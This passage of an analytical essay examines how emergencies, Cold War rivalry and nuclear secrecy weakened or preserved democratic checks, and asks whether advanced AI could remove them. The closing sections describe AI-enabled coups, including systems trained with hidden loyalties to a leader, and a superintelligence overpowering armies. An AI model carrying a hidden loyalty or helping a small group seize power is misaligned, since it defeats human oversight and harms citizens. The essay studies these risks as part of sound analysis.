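Lührmann and Rooney compare an emergency to a fever, which may be a symptom of an illness and also make it worse. Governments that already intend to weaken courts and legislatures may declare emergencies more often. If so, democracies will decline more often under emergencies even if the declarations do no harm.

In this invented example, democracy has an 11% risk of declining in each year under a government that wants to weaken the checks on its power, and a 1% risk under any other government. Declaring an emergency changes neither risk. But the first group of governments declares emergencies in 500 of its 700 years in office, and the second group in 1,500 of its 3,300.

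| | Years in office | Declines | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency, hostile government | 500 | 55 | 11% |
| Emergency, other government | 1,500 | 15 | 1% |
| All years with an emergency | 2,000 | 70 | 3.5% |
| No emergency, hostile government | 200 | 22 | 11% |
| No emergency, other government | 1,800 | 18 | 1% |
| All years without an emergency | 2,000 | 40 | 2% |

Decline is 75% more common in years with an emergency, although no declaration in the example had any effect. In reality, selection might explain only part of the gap. If a declaration raises the risk by the same proportion under every government, then

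observed ratio = effect of the declaration × effect of selection

If selection alone made decline 1.4 times as common, the declaration itself would raise the risk by 25%, because 1.25 × 1.4 = 1.75.

Adjusting for wealth and inequality does not remove the problem, because a rich and equal country can also elect a leader who wants to escape control. Researchers would have to measure a government's intentions before it declared the emergency, and a government that wants to escape control has good reason to hide them. The original threat causes a similar difficulty, because an attempted coup can both damage a democracy and prompt its government to declare an emergency.

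Some governments weaken checks without declaring an emergency, which creates an error in the opposite direction. The Israel Democracy Institute says India's government had the president issue so many orders that they amounted to undeclared rule by decree. Data on formal declarations would count such rule as normal government, which makes emergencies look less harmful by comparison. This error is probably smaller than the selection bias, but nobody has measured either well enough to give the true figure.

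### Emergency powers and natural disasters

The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt first found a way to compare emergency powers across countries. They then used natural disasters to study what those powers do, because governments can provoke political unrest but do not cause earthquakes.

Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024), in *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, scored 351 past and present constitutions from 0 (the tightest limits on emergency powers) to 1 (no effective limits). Half of the score measures how easily a government can declare an emergency, based on who declares it, who must approve it and what conditions justify it. The other half measures the powers the government gains, such as dissolving parliament, suspending rights, censoring the media or seizing property without compensation.

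Democracies and autocracies both average 0.31. Constitutions have also made it easier for one person to declare an emergency. Among those with emergency provisions, the share that let the head of state do so rose from 59% in 1950 to 81% in 2017. But the share of constitutions that limit how long an emergency lasts and require the legislature to approve any extension also rose, from 19% in 1979 to about 36% in 2017.

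The index leaves out ordinary statutes, so it would miss almost all of an American president's emergency powers and the disaster law that South Africa used against Covid-19. It also does not measure whether a check works in practice. Bjørnskov and Voigt place Hungary's 2011 constitution in a group they label "strong legislature", though its score of 0.71 is one of the highest they mention. In March 2020 Hungary's parliament let Prime Minister Viktor Orbán rule by decree indefinitely, as V-Dem's *Pandemic Backsliding* recounts. Orbán's party controlled that parliament, and Ackerman saw the same weakness in South Africa's rule.

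For the disasters themselves, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021), in *Emergencies*, used up to 1,511 yearly observations from 122 countries between 1990 and 2011. In simplified form, they estimated

ln(deaths) = α + β ln(people affected) + γ(emergency powers) + controls + error

For the powers a government gains in an emergency, γ was about +0.81; it should be negative if emergency powers help governments save lives. Countries typically differ by 0.18 on that part of the index, and e^(0.81 × 0.18) is about 1.16, so the country whose constitution granted more powers had roughly 16% more deaths in a disaster of the same size. The power to suspend rights accounted for most of this difference. How easily the government could declare an emergency made no clear difference to the number of deaths.

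Bjørnskov and Voigt think the most plausible explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power. Their own results make this doubtful. Declaring an emergency made no significant difference, either alone or in combination with generous powers. Powers that a government never invoked could hardly have caused deaths. Generous emergency provisions may simply be more common in badly governed countries, since constitutions, unlike the disasters, were within government control. The estimates for declarations are also imprecise, so they don't rule out that some governments used the powers well and others abused them.

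The study still counts against a common defence of emergency powers, because it found no sign that broader powers saved lives. Its claim that making emergencies easy to declare harms human rights has less support, because the relevant estimates for both human-rights measures in the main table of side effects are too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

Tighter rules on declaring emergencies may also work best for natural disasters, where abuse is less of a concern. In a separate analysis, Bjørnskov and Voigt found that governments declared more emergencies over natural disasters when the constitution made it easy, but not more over political turmoil. A government that wants emergency powers in a political fight apparently takes them whatever the procedure. In *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali classified 115 of 853 declarations as unlawful and found that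 unlawful emergencies were more common after political turmoil than after natural disasters.

### The Covid-19 pandemic

Covid-19 confronted almost every government with the same threat within a few months, which makes their decisions easier to compare. By 10 May 2020, 99 governments had declared an emergency over it. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021), in *This time is different?*, tracked up to 158 countries day by day and found that governments were more likely to declare an emergency if their constitutions gave them more extra powers during one. They conclude that the severity of the epidemic was irrelevant, but their table shows that the number of recorded infections also predicted declarations.

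They also warn that governments that declared emergencies may misuse their powers against journalists. They counted 132 events, such as arrests and new restrictions on the press, but found no significant difference between governments that had declared an emergency and those that had not. Among autocracies, 52% of those with generous emergency powers arrested journalists, compared with 16% of those with few. There was no clear difference among democracies.

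Many governments did not need to declare an emergency. Among democracies whose constitutions offered few extra emergency powers, 79% of those with weak powers to rule by decree declared an emergency, compared with 41% of those with strong decree powers. Argentina's president issued about fifty emergency decrees without declaring a state of emergency.

*Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt 2026) complicates the idea that strong legal institutions prevent abuse. It found that unlawful emergencies during the pandemic were substantially more common among democracies, and that a better rule of law raised the risk. In Bjørnskov and Voigt's earlier work with Khesali, unlawful emergencies had been more common among autocracies. One possible explanation is that courts, lawyers and journalists in law-abiding countries find violations that would go unnoticed elsewhere. Another is that democratic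 ministers improvised under pressure. Either way, an unlawful emergency is a poor measure of lasting harm, because a democracy may break its own rules and then correct the mistake.

V-Dem's researchers looked more directly at what governments did, including whether they set time limits, restricted the legislature or curbed the media. Their early brief forecast a high risk of democratic decline in 48 countries, but the results by July 2021 were more mixed. According to *COVID‐19 and democratic resilience*, which summarises V-Dem's data, 30 of the 44 states with major violations were autocracies, while 22 of the 30 with only minor ones were democracies. The number of states with no violations or only minor ones rose from 48 in the second quarter of 2020 to 83 a year later.

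Election schedules also recovered. *Democratic health in the corona pandemic* reports that only four elections went ahead as scheduled in April 2020, but that over the two years from February 2020 governments postponed 80 elections and held about twice as many on time. During the first eight months of 2020, no democracy postponed an election without agreeing on a new date.

These figures are encouraging, but they do not show that democratic institutions caused the restraint, since democracies also tend to be richer and to have better hospitals. The review *COVID-19 and democracy* cites work linking a stronger rule of law to a lower risk of democratic decline during the pandemic, but also studies arguing that the pandemic sped up an existing decline in El Salvador, India and elsewhere. The pandemic seems to have done the most damage where governments were already weakening the checks on their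 power, as one would expect given the selection problem.

### The US Supreme Court in wartime

The historical cases suggested that courts usually act too late. In *The Supreme Court During Crisis*, Epstein, Ho and colleagues (2005) tested whether judges also protect rights less in a crisis. They took every civil rights and liberties case that the US Supreme Court had decided over six decades and compared wartime cases with similar peacetime ones. The justices were more likely to rule against rights claims in wartime, but only in cases unrelated to the war, such as ordinary criminal cases.

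*The Effect of War on the Supreme Court*, a shorter account of the research, offers a possible explanation. In cases about the war itself, the justices may stop weighing liberty against security and instead ask whether the elected branches followed the proper process. This fits *Korematsu* and *Endo*, because Congress had backed the exclusion but nobody had authorised Endo's detention.

The finding on war-related cases is less reassuring than it looks. There are far fewer of them, so a real effect would be harder to detect. Governments also take more extreme measures in wartime, so if the Court strikes down the same share as in peacetime, it may be accepting some that it would otherwise have rejected. The Court also chooses most of its cases, so it can avoid a confrontation by declining to hear a case.

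The shift may not last long. Levey (2013) studied the Court's 1994 to 2004 terms and found that it became more conservative on civil liberties and criminal appeals after the September 2001 attacks, but only for two terms. Precedents from those terms can last much longer, hence the shorter account's advice that judges give wartime rulings less weight in peacetime.

### Applying the results to an AI crisis

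None of these studies includes a technology comparable to advanced AI, so they cannot give the probability that a democracy would survive an AI emergency. Their data also include no emergency in which a few private companies held most of the evidence about the danger. Any prediction has to start from the past emergencies most similar to an AI crisis.

A blackout caused by AI agents would have much in common with a natural disaster. The damage would be visible, and parties would probably agree on the need to act. If a president claimed that a rival power or a domestic developer was about to seize control with AI, the situation would be closer to political turmoil. Unlawful states of emergency have been more common during political turmoil than after natural disasters, and constitutional hurdles have done less to prevent declarations.

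An AI race might produce many small exceptions but no declaration of emergency, so every data set of formal emergencies would record those years as normal. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession* gives another reason to look beyond declarations. It tentatively argues that terrorism harms democracy mainly by speeding up the growth of the state and corroding democratic politics, rather than through emergency powers. A long AI race could also have both of these effects.

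If a government declared an emergency for the length of a race, small yearly risks would add up. Over ten years, a 2% yearly risk of democratic decline comes to about 18%, and a 3.5% risk to about 30%. The gap would be much smaller if selection explains most of the association. The calculation also assumes that AI leaves the yearly risk unchanged, but in every emergency in these data, the government needed large numbers of people to carry out its orders.

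## Long rivalry and secrecy: the Cold War and nuclear weapons

Formal declarations are a poor guide to how a long rivalry affects liberal institutions. President Truman declared a national emergency in December 1950, during the Korean War, and it stayed in force until 1978, through both crisis and calm. Understanding the effects of decades of rivalry requires looking at what the American government did during the Cold War, including what it hid from its citizens.

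### Lasswell's prediction

In *The Garrison State*, the political scientist Harold Lasswell (1941) expected soldiers to replace businessmen as the most powerful group in society. He used the term "garrison state" for a society reorganised around permanent readiness for war and ruled by "specialists on violence".

His argument starts with air war, which exposed civilians to the same danger as soldiers. He called this the socialisation of danger. Rulers would then judge every social change by what it added to fighting strength. They would also have to manage morale through propaganda, a universal duty to work and somewhat more equal incomes, because discontented workers can easily halt an assembly line. Officers would learn the skills of managers and publicists. They would use war scares to keep people willing to go without consumer goods. Scares that never end in fighting lose their effect,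 so officers would sometimes want a real war.

Lasswell thought the rulers of a garrison state would abolish legislatures or reduce them to short ceremonial meetings. Plebiscites would replace elections, and rival parties and independent associations would disappear, while officials went on praising democracy. He called this a probable picture rather than a firm forecast. He noted that great powers had often given soldiers enormous authority in emergencies, but that a garrison state would need people to accept this authority as permanent.

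Both sides of the American debate about foreign wars used this fear. The National Interest's *Foreign War Has Not Made America a Garrison State* reports that opponents of intervention thought fighting abroad would militarise the country, while supporters replied that a Europe under German control would force the United States to arm permanently. Advocates of an AI race argue similarly today that falling behind would reduce liberty more than racing would.

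### Friedberg's explanation

*In the Shadow of the Garrison State* (Friedberg, 2000) examines why the prediction failed for the United States. It studies how the government obtained money, soldiers, weapons, research and industrial capacity between 1945 and about 1961. In each case, Friedberg finds that officials seriously considered an option that would have required a stronger central state than the one they ended up with.

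He attributes this mainly to institutions and ideas. The separation of powers gave opponents many places to block a plan. Americans, including some of the country's highest officials, also distrusted state power, so calling a proposal "statist" damaged it. Congress, for example, refused Truman's repeated requests for universal military training, though it kept a selective draft. Friedberg acknowledges that some southern Democrats wanted a weak federal government because they were racists, and he thinks the most determined opponents of state power would have left American allies dangerously exposed.

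A rival explanation is that nuclear weapons let a weak government deter a strong enemy cheaply. Friedberg replies that nuclear weapons did not dictate the American strategy, since costlier strategies had powerful supporters. He adds that the Soviet Union also had nuclear weapons and built a far more intrusive state. Both explanations probably apply, because Congress could refuse universal military training more safely when bombers offered another way to deter an attack.

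A review in the Claremont Review of Books raises a different objection, that resistance to military spending may have prolonged the Cold War if greater pressure would have broken the Soviet Union sooner. Nobody can test that, and greater pressure might also have started a war. Friedberg acknowledges that he does not set out to assess how the Cold War affected American law and domestic politics, which is a larger gap for understanding liberal institutions.

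### Spending, loyalty and secret agencies

Defence spending was about 37% of American output near the end of the Second World War, about 14% in 1953, 9% in 1960, 6% in the mid-1980s and 3% in 2000. Estimates for the Soviet Union in the 1980s are rough but often reach 15% or more. Lasswell expected rulers to hold down consumption, but American households bought houses, cars and televisions in record numbers. Friedberg is clearly right about spending, although the share fell partly because the economy grew, and the armed forces never shrank back to their size before the Second World War.

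Loyalty programmes fit Lasswell's argument better. In March 1947 Truman ordered loyalty checks on every federal employee. Boards could recommend dismissal if they saw "reasonable grounds" to think someone disloyal, and the accused often could not find out who had informed on them. By 1956 about 2,700 people had lost their jobs and some 12,000 had resigned. In 1951 the Supreme Court upheld prison sentences for leaders of the Communist Party. But the Senate censured Joseph McCarthy, the best-known accuser, in 1954, and in 1957 the Court made it very difficult to prosecute Communists in this way. This recovery came while the rivalry was still intense, five years before the Cuban missile crisis.

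Rivalry sometimes helped liberal institutions. The introduction to *How Has War Shaped American Democracy?* (Crawford and Evangelista, 2025) cites scholars who find that wars have expanded civil and political rights as well as restricting them. In 1952 the Justice Department supported the families who went on to win *Brown v. Board of Education*, telling the Supreme Court that racial segregation provided material for communist propaganda.

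The secret agencies are the strongest evidence for Lasswell. Congress created the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) in 1947, and Truman set up the National Security Agency in 1952 through a secret memorandum. No congressional committee examined them thoroughly until 1975. A Senate inquiry under Frank Church then found that the CIA had opened more than 200,000 letters, that the National Security Agency had collected millions of Americans' telegrams, and that the FBI had tried to break up lawful political groups and ruin Martin Luther King. Congress responded by creating permanent intelligence committees and, in 1978, the secret surveillance court.

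The resistance Friedberg describes worked against taxes and conscription because everyone could see them. It did little against the agencies because the people who would have objected did not know what the agencies were doing. This weakness has grown since 2001. According to Crawford and Evangelista, the legal scholar Harold Koh finds that a president can use special operations, cyberweapons and AI almost without congressional oversight, and the economist Linda Bilmes finds that governments labelled much war spending as emergency spending, which made it harder to follow. Citizens also have less reason to resist a war that needs few soldiers and no new taxes.

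### Hiding the Manhattan Project

The atomic bomb was the product of a race. Roosevelt approved uranium research in October 1939 because he thought the United States could not let Hitler be the only one with such a weapon, according to the Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010).

At first the army paid for the atomic bomb project with money that Congress had voted for other military purposes, but by early 1944 it needed more than it could divert. Pry (2010), in *The Role of Congress in the Strategic Posture of the United States*, quotes General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, as saying that Secretary of War Henry Stimson, General George Marshall and the scientist Vannevar Bush explained the bomb to three House leaders, who agreed to the spending. Under the arrangement Groves described, the War Department would tell Speaker Sam Rayburn in advance where the appropriations bill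 hid the money, and the leaders would tell a few members of the Appropriations Committee not to question those items. Four senators received a similar briefing.

The bill included $800 million under the heading "expediting production". Catie Edmondson, a New York Times reporter interviewed in Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, searched the floor debates and found no one who had asked about it. She also retells Rayburn's story of seeing a congressman who had been briefed talking to a journalist. Rayburn took the journalist aside and told him that a good American would not write about it, and the journalist did not.

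Senator Harry Truman came closest to exposing the project. His committee investigated waste in defence contracts, and in June 1943 it began asking about land purchases near Pasco, Washington, where the army was about to build its plutonium plant. OSTI's *Harry Truman* recounts that Groves asked Stimson for help, and that Stimson telephoned Truman, who agreed to leave the matter alone. The War Department later refused to let his committee visit the site. Patterson (1945), Stimson's deputy, reported in an internal memo that Congress was growing impatient with a huge project that members could officially learn nothing about. Albert Engel, a Republican congressman who travelled to military sites at his own expense looking for waste, kept asking until he got permission to see the plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Truman received a full account only after Roosevelt's death made him president.

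Leaders of both parties in Congress had consented to the secrecy, which was better than the executive keeping the secret alone. But seven or eight people consented on behalf of more than 500 colleagues, and they had little chance to reconsider. By late 1944 an American scientific mission in Europe had found that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, yet hardly anyone in Congress knew enough to ask whether the reason for the race still held. The secrecy also failed against the next rival, the Soviet Union, whose spies, as Pry notes, had penetrated the project.

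### Civilian control and restricted data

In October 1945 the War Department backed a bill that would have let serving officers sit on a powerful atomic commission. Pry reports that at a House hearing a congressman asked Groves whether the bill would leave Congress with no role except appropriations, and Groves said yes. Many of the project's scientists campaigned against the bill, and Senator Brien McMahon proposed a different one.

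Truman signed McMahon's Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946. It put atomic energy under the control of an Atomic Energy Commission of five civilians, whom the president would appoint with the Senate's consent. Civilian control took the form of a state monopoly, in which the Commission would own all fissionable material (the uranium and plutonium used to make bombs) and nearly all the plants that produced it.

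The Act also created a category called restricted data, which covered all information about making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material or using it to generate power, unless the Commission released it. Unlike other secrets, restricted data is secret without an official having to classify it. Because it is "born secret", a physicist who worked out a bomb design at home, without seeing any government papers, might commit a crime by publishing it. McMahon's first draft had put more emphasis on spreading scientific knowledge, but news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada in early 1946 made Congress more concerned with secrecy. The Act took control of the bomb away from the military, but it also placed civilians under a broader secrecy rule than the country had ever had in peacetime.

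### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

The Act set up a committee of nine senators and nine representatives to oversee the Commission, and few congressional committees have had so much power over an executive agency. The Commission had to keep it "fully and currently informed", a much stronger duty than answering questions. The committee could also send bills to both chambers, which joint committees normally cannot do, and it later gained control over the Commission's budget authorisations.

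The Joint Committee mostly used that power to press for more nuclear development, including the hydrogen bomb, nuclear submarines and civilian reactors. Even before the committee existed, McMahon had urged the navy to plan for atomic war at sea without waiting for test results, according to Pry. Several of the committee's leading members came from states with nuclear plants or laboratories, such as Washington, Tennessee and New Mexico. Secrecy also drew members closer to the agency they oversaw and its contractors, because they could discuss the most important matters with no one else.

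The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy held public hearings on radioactive fallout in 1957 and 1959, but by the early 1970s critics of reactor safety regarded it as an ally of the industry. In 1974 Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission so that the same agency would no longer both promote and regulate nuclear power, and in 1977 it abolished the Joint Committee. Full access had kept the committee well informed but gave its members no reason to be sceptical, and other legislators had too little information to raise doubts themselves.

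### *United States v. Progressive*

In 1979 the government tried to enforce the born-secret rule against the press. The journalist Howard Morland had worked out the basic design of the hydrogen bomb from published sources, interviews and tours of weapons plants, and had written an article about it for the magazine The Progressive. The government asked a federal court in Wisconsin for a prior restraint, an order that forbids publication in advance. American courts almost never grant one. In 1971 the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War.

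Judge Robert Warren granted the order. He reasoned that the Atomic Energy Act authorised it and that wrongly allowing publication might contribute to nuclear war, while wrongly blocking it would only delay an article. Any judge who compares a delay with a possible catastrophe will tend to rule the same way, even if the catastrophe is very unlikely.

The order lasted about six months. In September another paper published a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, containing much of the same information, and the government dropped its case. Morland's article appeared in November. Because no appeal court ruled, nobody knows whether the born-secret rule is constitutional when applied to someone who used only public sources. The case shows that a court may silence the press over a technology it considers catastrophic, but that this achieves little once several people can work out the secret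 independently.

### Dahl on rule by experts

Robert Dahl, a political scientist at Yale, argued in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985) that Americans had surrendered control of nuclear policy rather than delegated it. People who delegate a decision can judge the results and take the power back, but most citizens and legislators knew too little about nuclear strategy to do either. Dahl called the result guardianship, after Plato's idea that those with superior knowledge should rule.

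He thought that guardians would need, besides technical skill, better moral judgement than other people and a reliable commitment to putting the public's interest above their own. Training in physics or strategy produces neither quality. How many foreign civilians a country may threaten to kill is a moral question. Even on technical matters the experts had little evidence, because nobody had fought a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons.

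The decision to build the hydrogen bomb supports his argument. In October 1949 the Commission's scientific advisers, led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, unanimously opposed a crash programme, partly on moral grounds. Other eminent physicists wanted one, and Truman sided with them in January 1950. Scientists with similar technical knowledge had disagreed about what was right and what the Soviet Union would do.

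Defenders of the experts can point out that no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but it is hard to know how much of that was skill. In 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs, one of which went through most of the steps needed to explode. Defenders can also note that a president who learns of incoming missiles has only minutes to act and can't consult anyone, but governments take years to decide how many missiles to build, where to put them and who may fire them.

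Dahl may also have underestimated the public. Protests against fallout helped bring about the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Scientists outside government could measure radioactive strontium in milk and children's teeth without a security clearance, so citizens had evidence that officials did not control. The public had almost no influence where it lacked such evidence, as with plans for targeting missiles. Dahl proposed that randomly chosen citizens spend about a year studying an issue, but they too would need access to secret information.

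### How far the comparison with AI holds

In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, Ferguson (2026) compares the AI race with the nuclear rivalry of the late 1950s and early 1960s and calls for a similar détente, based on AI arms control. The comparison is stronger on some points than on others.

Private companies build frontier AI, mostly with private money. Statecraft puts the $800 million of 1944 at roughly $12 billion today. At that rate, the whole Manhattan Project, which cost about $2.2 billion, would come to about $33 billion, less than half of what Microsoft spent in 2025. Congress could have stopped the bomb by refusing funds, if it had known, but it cannot stop the companies that way. A president cannot easily hide an industry that advertises its products, though a centralised government project would make concealment possible again. The government also had more expertise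 of its own in the nuclear case, because the Atomic Energy Commission owned its laboratories. Ferguson puts the budget of the federal centre that evaluates AI at $10 million, less than some senior researchers earn. Its staff would depend on the companies they assess even more than the Joint Committee depended on the Commission.

Nuclear controls have also worked better on materials than on ideas. A country that knows how a bomb works still needs uranium or plutonium, and inspectors can weigh both. A thief can copy an AI model's weights in hours. Classifying AI research as "restricted data" would therefore copy the control over ideas, which the *Progressive* case showed to be the weakest part of the nuclear system. Advanced chips and large data centres are the closest equivalent to uranium, because they are scarce, bulky and hard to make.

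A government monopoly on AI, like the one on nuclear technology in 1946, would be far more harmful because AI has so many civilian uses. Almost nobody outside the government needed plutonium, yet Congress still opened reactors to private companies after eight years. Hospitals, schools and small firms already use AI, so a born-secret rule, which classifies information from the moment it is created, would cover much ordinary work. Wide use also weakens the case for guardianship, or leaving decisions to experts, because voters have direct experience of AI, though not of the unreleased systems that may be most dangerous.

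The AI race has a similar number of leading actors to the nuclear one. Ferguson counts two superpowers and about five companies, though perhaps only two companies and at most a dozen. But the Soviet Union needed four years to match the first American bomb, while estimates of China's lag in AI run from a few months to about eighteen months. A small group of leaders may not stay small for long, and détente between two governments would not bind everyone who could catch up. The superpowers also did not agree to limit their missiles until 1972, twenty-seven years after Hiroshima, and they could verify the numbers by counting silos from satellites.

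AI is also changing faster. Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act just under a year after Hiroshima. If task horizons for well-specified software tasks double every 131 days, as METR estimated in January, they would lengthen almost sevenfold in that time. A legislature could still decide who must inform whom, because a duty to keep a committee "fully and currently informed" works for any model, whereas a list of forbidden techniques would probably be out of date before the regulator finished writing it.

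## Whether advanced AI removes the checks that held in earlier crises

In earlier crises, the people a government or plotter relied on sometimes refused to obey. In March 1920 rebel troops occupied Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist politician, as chancellor. Senior civil servants would not work for him, the central bank would not give him money, and a general strike cut off power and transport. Kapp gave up after four days. In August 1991 an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed the next day.

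Advanced AI could make this kind of refusal matter much less. The argument that it would thereby end liberal institutions has four premises:

1. Liberal institutions last partly because rulers need soldiers, officials, workers and taxpayers, who can refuse to cooperate.
2. AI could do the work of those people.
3. Whoever controls the leading AI system could outpace everyone else.
4. Existing rules would not bind anyone with that much power.

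AI could also replace people slowly and under many different owners, in which case citizens would lose their leverage without anyone seizing power.

### Soldiers and officials who can refuse

Refusing orders was never a reliable check. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops into Beijing against protesters, so the Chinese leadership jailed him and used other commanders. Refusal works when enough people refuse at once, or when plotters fear that they will.

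If a plot needs 20 commanders to obey, and each independently has a 90% chance of obeying, the chance that all 20 obey is 0.9^20, or about 12%. If 20 copies of one AI model replace the commanders, that chance could be close to 90%, because identical copies will usually respond to an order in the same way. The real difference is smaller, since human commanders also copy one another. The copies' uniformity can also help prevent a plot, because if the developer has trained the model well to refuse, all 20 will refuse.

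*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways in which AI could help a small group take power. A leader could openly replace staff loyal to the constitution with AI loyal to the leader. Someone could train a hidden loyalty into a system that the armed forces or other agencies later adopt. Or a few people could keep exclusive access to AI far better than anyone else's at strategy, cyberattack or weapons design. The paper recommends that developers and governments agree on rules against using AI for coups, test systems for hidden loyalties and share powerful capabilities among bodies that can check one another.

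A plotter today could replace analysts and programmers with AI much more easily than police or infantry, so AI would probably replace people in surveillance and administration first. Even that would weaken whistleblowing, which is an important check. The bulk collection of Americans' telephone records ended after Edward Snowden exposed it, and an agency that used AI for the same work would employ fewer people who could reveal it.

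### What a lead is worth

Michael Dickens argues in *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* that artificial superintelligence (ASI) would probably produce a global dictatorship, even if a democracy built it and it did exactly what its owner wanted. He imagines that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, builds the first ASI and the head of the programme decides to take power. The ASI defeats any troops the president sends to seize the data centres, and DARPA refuses if Congress orders it to hand over the system. Katzke and Futerman saw the same danger in winning an AI race.

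One reader of Dickens's argument objected that DARPA would probably hand the system to the government, and that Robert Oppenheimer did not seize power after building the atomic bomb. But Oppenheimer never had an air force to deliver it, and a bomb cannot collect taxes or arrest opponents. Another reader raised the more serious objection that there might be many superintelligences, not one. Dickens also takes the claim that a superintelligence could defeat any army from writers who were worried about AI escaping human control. If that claim is wrong, his argument fails.

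Dickens thinks liberal democracy might survive if AI improves slowly, many people control it at every stage, and each new generation is too weak to overpower all the existing copies of the previous one. He doubts this will happen, because frontier models need supercomputers, each generation costs more, and spreading the models widely would make misuse easier.

Task horizons offer one way to express the gap between a leader and a follower. If both improve at the same steady rate, then

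leader's horizon ÷ follower's horizon = 2^(lead ÷ doubling time)

If the leader is four months ahead and the horizon doubles every four months, the leader's horizon is twice as long as the follower's. If the horizon doubles every month, the same lead makes it 2^4, or 16, times as long.

| Lead | Doubling every four months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 times | 16 times |
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 64 times |
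| 18 months | 23 times | 262,144 times |

Doubling every four months is close to METR's estimate for software tasks. Monthly doubling is hypothetical and would probably require AI to speed up its own development a great deal. The largest figure assumes 18 monthly doublings in a row, which nobody has reason to expect. But the table does show that a company could stay the same number of months behind and still fall much further behind in capability, because everyone had begun to improve faster.

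These multiples measure capability, not power. On the success curve that METR fits, with its steepness β set to 1 for simplicity, a leader with a 32-hour horizon would complete half of all 32-hour tasks, and a follower with a 16-hour horizon would complete a third. If the gap were sixteenfold, the follower would complete only about 6% of them. But if a takeover required completing ten such tasks in a row, with no second attempts, even the leader would have only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of success.

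Power also depends on how many copies each side can run, who has factories and weapons, whose orders officials obey, and how quickly opponents react. A follower with more chips could make more attempts at each task. But even a small gap could matter a great deal if it let the leader find flaws in a rival's networks that the rival's own AI could not find and fix. We therefore cannot infer from a fourfold or sixteenfold lead on a benchmark whether the leader could defy a court.

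### Losing leverage without a coup

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes how people could lose control of their institutions without anyone seizing power. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people's work and participation. If AI becomes cheaper and better than human workers, companies that keep them will lose to companies that don't. Governments will then get most of their revenue from AI profits and have less reason to listen to citizens. AI will also produce more of the news and entertainment that shape what people want. Each change makes the others harder to reverse. For example, companies that no longer need workers can spend their profits on lobbying.

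Elections and courts might continue, as the Roman senate did under Augustus, but matter less and less. The paper compares such governments with states that live on oil revenue, which hardly need their citizens and so can ignore them.

### The case that markets and elections will adapt

The fullest reply is *Liberalism Forever* (August 2026), by the philosopher Goldstein and the law professor Salib. They compare today's pessimists with Karl Marx, who saw real pressures towards low wages and concentrated wealth in the nineteenth century and predicted that a crisis would end capitalism. Instead, wages rose far above their level in his time, and democracies built welfare states that nobody could have described in advance. Goldstein and Salib expect liberal institutions to adapt to AI in ways just as hard to foresee.

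They give three reasons to keep markets. First, an AI planner could process far more data than Soviet officials could, but much of the relevant information is not in any data set. People reveal what they want, and sometimes discover it, only by choosing among products at real prices. Second, markets allocate goods efficiently. Economists have proved that if a competitive market has no failures such as monopoly or pollution, even a perfect planner could not make one person better off without making someone else worse off. A government can still use taxes and transfers to reduce inequality. Third, competition rewards companies that invent things. AI might even reduce some market failures by making it cheaper to check quality, detect fraud and enforce contracts.

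Goldstein and Salib concede that one argument for democracy may become weaker. Majority voting pools what many people know, which will matter less if AI makes individual predictions very accurate. They think four other arguments will survive:

- A leader who needs the support of half the voters can win it more cheaply with schools, roads and research than with private favours. A leader who needs only a few supporters can simply pay them.
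- The rich can promise to share their wealth when they fear a revolution, but they may break the promise once the danger passes. Giving everyone the vote makes the promise hard to withdraw.
- Voters can correct mistakes without knowing the best policy. They need only notice that things are going badly and remove the government.
- Elections, legislatures and rights help people with different values to compromise, which will matter more if AI systems and altered humans widen the range of values.

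They also answer the argument about gradual disempowerment. A majority that lost its wages to AI would vote to redistribute the profits rather than starve. People would then still be the main customers, and companies would still make what people want. The comparison with oil states is misleading because Hazem Beblawi, the economist who developed the theory, applied it to states that live mainly on income from abroad and need few citizens to collect it. AI profits would come from the domestic economy, and the government would depend on the owners of AI to pay taxes. Norway has also remained responsive to its citizens despite its oil. If one company owned all the AI, a majority could vote to tax it heavily or take it over.

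All these arguments about elections assume that a leader who loses will leave office. If AI could do the work of the army and the civil service, a leader might need only the few people who controlled it. A leader with $1 trillion to spend on supporters could give 50 million people only $20,000 each, so public services may be a better way to win their votes. The same money would give 1,000 people $1 billion each. The theory that Goldstein and Salib use to defend democracy therefore also predicts that public services would suffer if AI made voters unnecessary.

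Critics can also question whether owners of AI would have as much leverage as workers. A government can seize a data centre and keep it running, which it cannot do with a striking engineer's skill. But a majority could not expropriate a company if nobody could enforce the law against it.

Goldstein and Salib suggest that rulers might still fear revolt, because technology may give ordinary people powerful weapons. They add that AI agents with their own goals might bargain with rulers for a share of the wealth. But weapons that could deter a tyrant could also kill very large numbers of other people, and AI agents that bargain for themselves may not bargain for citizens.

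They also doubt that any single institution would come to dominate the world, since none ever has and free countries divide power to prevent it. They do not see why people in a plural society would agree to such a concentration of power. But someone plotting to seize power does not need their agreement, and legislatures are most willing to hand over power in an arms race or an emergency.

Their case is much stronger if the change takes decades. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil, and citizens could similarly spread the ownership of AI while they still had economic and military leverage. Goldstein and Salib also think present institutions must change. If every AI had a vote, whoever bought the most computing power could buy the election. They suggest constitutional rules that deny the vote to AI that merely serves its owner, or that cap the share of votes AI can cast.

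### The narrow corridor

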